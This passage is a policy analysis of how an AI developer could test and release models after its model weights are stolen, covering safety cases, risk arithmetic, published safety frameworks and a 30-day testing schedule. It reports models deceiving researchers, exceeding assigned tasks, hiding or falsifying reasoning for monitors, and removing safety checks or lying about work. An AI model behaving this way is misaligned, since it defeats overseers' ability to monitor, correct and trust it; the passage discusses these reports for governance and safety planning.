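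The developer's general arguments for safety also need rewriting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, bases its case about misalignment partly on claims about the models themselves. For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that they have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. These claims would also apply to a stolen copy, at least until the thief retrained it. Other claims are about what would happen if the first group were wrong. Anthropic argues that harm from misbehaving models is likely to be contained because it monitors internal use, confines models to sandboxes, reviews the code they write and secures their weights. A thief's computers have none of these protections unless the thief builds them. Anthropic also considers the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment low, but a thief could engineer it.

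The developer could take its existing safety case, remove every claim that depends on the model running on its own computers, and see how much is left. This is mostly desk work and might take a few days. It would give a rough estimate of how likely the stolen copy is to cause a disaster by accident. A government would want that estimate, and only the developer could easily produce it.

### "It is already out, so our release adds little risk"

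This argument is mostly wrong, as simple arithmetic shows, though it sounds like common sense and someone in the company will make it.

Suppose that the thief's copy has a chance *t* of leading to a disaster and that a hurried release would independently have a chance *r* of causing one. Without the theft, the release would add *r* to the total risk. With the theft, it adds *r*(1 − *t*), because in some cases the thief would already have caused the disaster. If *t* is 10% and *r* is 1%, the release adds 0.9 percentage points instead of 1. The theft makes the release look minor by comparison, but it reduces the risk the release adds by only a tenth.

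The argument is stronger if the thief's copy reaches the same people that the release would reach. Suppose a share *q* of the danger from the release comes from people who could use the stolen copy anyway. The release then adds roughly *r*(1 − *q*)(1 − *t*). If the thief is an intelligence service that keeps the model to itself, *q* is close to zero. If the thief sells access to criminals, *q* might be a half, and the release adds about half as much risk as it would if *q* were zero. If the weights are on the open internet, *q* is close to one among people with the skill and computers to run them, and the argument is nearly right.

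All of these numbers are invented, but the formula shows that "out" can mean either out of the developer's control or available to everyone. The argument holds only in the second sense, and in the first weeks a developer will seldom know which situation it is in. If it wrongly assumes the model is available to everyone, it can't take back what misusers learned in the meantime, whereas wrongly assuming the opposite mainly loses it some sales.

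Lowering the release standard after a theft would also create a bad incentive, because a developer with poor security would face easier tests than a careful one as a result of its own failure. This incentive could have an effect even if no developer planned to exploit it.

Helping network defenders is a better reason to release the model, and it can justify a risk that the company would otherwise refuse. But it is a reason for a limited release, and the company would have to test whether the model is good enough at hacking to be worth giving to defenders.

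### What the published frameworks allow

Several developers have written the "others are doing it" argument into their safety frameworks, but none seems to have had theft in mind.

OpenAI's is the most explicit. It applies if another frontier developer "might develop or release a system with High or Critical capability" without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the level of safeguards it requires in that area, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line when the framework appeared.

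The wording of OpenAI's clause is a poor fit for a thief who uses the model in secret. An intelligence service isn't a frontier AI developer, although a company that receives the weights from one could be. Copying a model isn't developing it, although retraining the copy might count. Secret use also isn't release, which matters because OpenAI's announcement described the clause more narrowly, as covering a developer that "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI could be sure of the stolen model's abilities because it built the model, but it would struggle to rigorously confirm how the thief was protecting it.

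If OpenAI decided that the clause did apply, it could easily stay "more protective" than a thief with no safeguards, so that condition would offer the public almost no protection. The requirement to acknowledge the change publicly would offer more, since the company could hardly explain the change without revealing the theft. The condition about overall risk matters most, and whether OpenAI could meet it depends on *q*. If the thief is keeping the model to itself, weaker safeguards on a public release would increase the risk.

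The clause also covers only safeguards, so it lets OpenAI require less protection but not skip the tests of what a model can do. In practice OpenAI would need those tests to judge the overall risk.

Another part of OpenAI's framework could also justify weaker safeguards after a theft, and it doesn't require a public announcement. When OpenAI's internal safety advisers decide whether safeguards are sufficient, they may take into account the baseline risk from other organisations' deployments. A stolen copy running in a foreign laboratory is arguably one of those deployments. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and it would be worth closing this gap when it does.

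Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now thinks that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It may therefore argue that its models add relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". When it does so because industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how that affected the decision, and describe what it has done to raise public awareness. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve.

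The word "unavoidably" is hard to apply to a company whose own model was stolen, because the risk comes from its own system and better security might have prevented it. A board that reads carefully should reject the argument for that reason, but a board in the middle of a crisis may miss this.

A theft could more easily undermine a different Anthropic commitment. If Anthropic has a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A thief with the weights would have such a model immediately, so the theft could end the commitment on the day Anthropic discovered it, without any argument that the model had become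 safer. American rivals are close enough that the promise may rarely apply even without a theft. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and it has since delayed a training run for security reasons when it had no such lead.

Google's wording is the clearest on theft. Google may consider "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models" when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. A thief's private copy isn't publicly available, so it shouldn't count. Google doesn't mention other companies' models when it describes how to judge protections for models that reach its threshold for AI research. This is sensible because the danger from those models comes largely from what happens inside the company.

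In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, supports Anthropic's change with reservations. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but it worries that other developers will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A theft would be an even better excuse, because the public would sympathise with the victim.

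### What companies have done under pressure

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds, from the same report, that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester told the Financial Times, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Both articles rely on the Financial Times report, so they count as one source.

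Less time doesn't necessarily mean less testing. In the framework it published the same month, OpenAI said it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them. Automated tests are much faster, so some of the time was probably saved harmlessly. But they can't replace laboratory studies or weeks of ordinary use, and a tester with five days doesn't have time for either. The pressure in this case came from commercial rivals, who were weaker competitors than a thief with OpenAI's own model would be.

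By August 2026 OpenAI was behaving differently. After the Hugging Face break-in and the first results on Astra, it paused some of its training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run until August 28, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. It released the model on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In the 27 days between the first warning and the release, the company tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. It could do this so quickly partly because it had been building up its protections against hacking with each launch since February, so a company starting from nothing would need longer.

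OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that a company will act on a bad test result. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 as a large improvement on GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The New York Times separately reported that the model fell short of safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

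This case shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a launch because of behaviour tests, which are the easiest tests to argue with. It is weaker evidence about a company whose model has just been stolen, which would be giving up more if that were its only new model. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, less than four weeks old, so customers had a good model to buy in the meantime. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision probably set it back about a month.

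If someone had stolen GPT-6.1 Astra in September, the thief would have had a model that deceives its users, and might not have known that it did. OpenAI would have known, because it had finished the tests. It could have told the American government, and perhaps the thief's government, something specific about the danger. Neither side in *AI 2027* ever has that conversation.

The newest evidence concerns employees' fears, not test results. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people who know the internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. According to them, some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.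 Staff are debating whether to keep future models inside the companies and whether to train new ones at all. Several said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, but neither company denied the basic account. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

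If companies keep their best models internal, the gap between those models and the ones anyone can buy will grow, and a stolen model will be worth more to the thief. The internal models would also never go through the tests that come before a launch. A developer that keeps its best models internal should therefore run the full set of capability tests on them, assuming that somebody will eventually steal one.

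### How each choice affects the tests

The table shows what each of the developer's five choices would probably do to its tests if managers let the choice set the timetable.

| Choice | Dangerous capabilities | Behaviour and honesty | Safeguards | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell others | Leave alone, but run first | Leave alone | Postpone by a few days | Leave alone |
| Speed up the next model | Skip on the stolen model, shorten on the next | Shorten | Postpone until a launch | Skip |
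| Release early | Leave alone | Shorten | Shorten | Shorten |
| Publish the weights | Shorten | Shorten | Skip most | Shorten |
| Finish the tests | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

A company that publishes the weights can skip most safeguard tests because a downloaded model has no filters or account monitoring. It should run longer capability tests, but if it is publishing to beat the thief, it won't want to wait for the retraining those tests require. A limited release disrupts testing less than a general one because the company can postpone the filter tests and has time for the rest.

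Moving faster always shortens the behaviour tests. Those tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and the developer itself will suffer the failures they look for. If managers agree to protect only one kind of test from schedule pressure, it should probably be this one. Capability tests are less likely to be cut short, because their first results arrive within days and the government will be asking for them.

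### A 30-day schedule

The company can avoid most of the delay by testing the model and preparing its release at the same time. The schedule below uses the earlier example of a model that is unusually good at hacking, stolen on January 13, 2027 and due to go on sale on April 13.

| Days | Tests | Preparing a release |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 (January 13–15) | Identify the stolen version and keep a sealed copy. Check the company's own weights for changes. Start automated capability tests without safeguards. | Call the FBI. Hold the next large training run. List the makers of the most widely used software. |
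| 4–7 (to January 19) | Finish the automated tests. Give outside testers access. Remove the company's own protections from its safety case and see what is left. | Send the government a first summary. Start vetting users. |
| 8–14 (to January 26) | Experts test hacking and biological abilities. Retrain a copy to be as harmful as possible. Run behaviour tests on the stolen version and the newest one. | Report flaws to software makers as testers find them. Build a service that delivers only repairs and alerts. |
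| 15 (January 27) | Decide whether the newest version behaves well enough to work inside other companies' systems. | If so, admit the first 50 software makers. If not, give them results only. |
| 16–24 (to February 5) | Turn any failures that users report into new tests. Start testing filters, with the testers using the weights. | Offer results-only access to hospitals and power companies. |
| 25–30 (to February 11) | Repeat the capability tests with better tools. Collect the outside testers' first findings. | Decide whether to keep, move or cancel the April 13 launch. |

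Defenders should get the newest version that has passed the behaviour tests, because it will usually be safer to use than the stolen version and at least as good at finding flaws. The warnings should still be based on the stolen version.

The schedule is tight but plausible, since OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to a public launch in 27 days. It relies on dividing the work among capability testers, behaviour testers and the engineers who build access systems. These are mostly separate teams that compete mainly for computing power. The company can free up computing power by delaying the next large training run, which it should do anyway until it knows how the thief got in.

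Some steps don't fit into a month. The outside testers start in the first week, so the 30 days Anthropic allows for outside comments would end a few days after the schedule does. A safeguard test as long as Anthropic's bug bounties would last until the summer. The schedule therefore ends on day 30 with a decision about the launch rather than the launch itself, and the company still has two months to test filters if it keeps to April 13. If the company discovers the theft a month late, the thief's copy will be running by about day 30. In that case, the software makers should get results-only access in the first week, before the behaviour tests are finished, and a person should check every repair.

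The company should also decide in advance what would make it stop. If one of the first 50 users finds the model removing a safety check or lying about its work, the company should pause access and fix the fault before continuing, as OpenAI did with its long-running model in July. It should do this even if it then misses the April launch.
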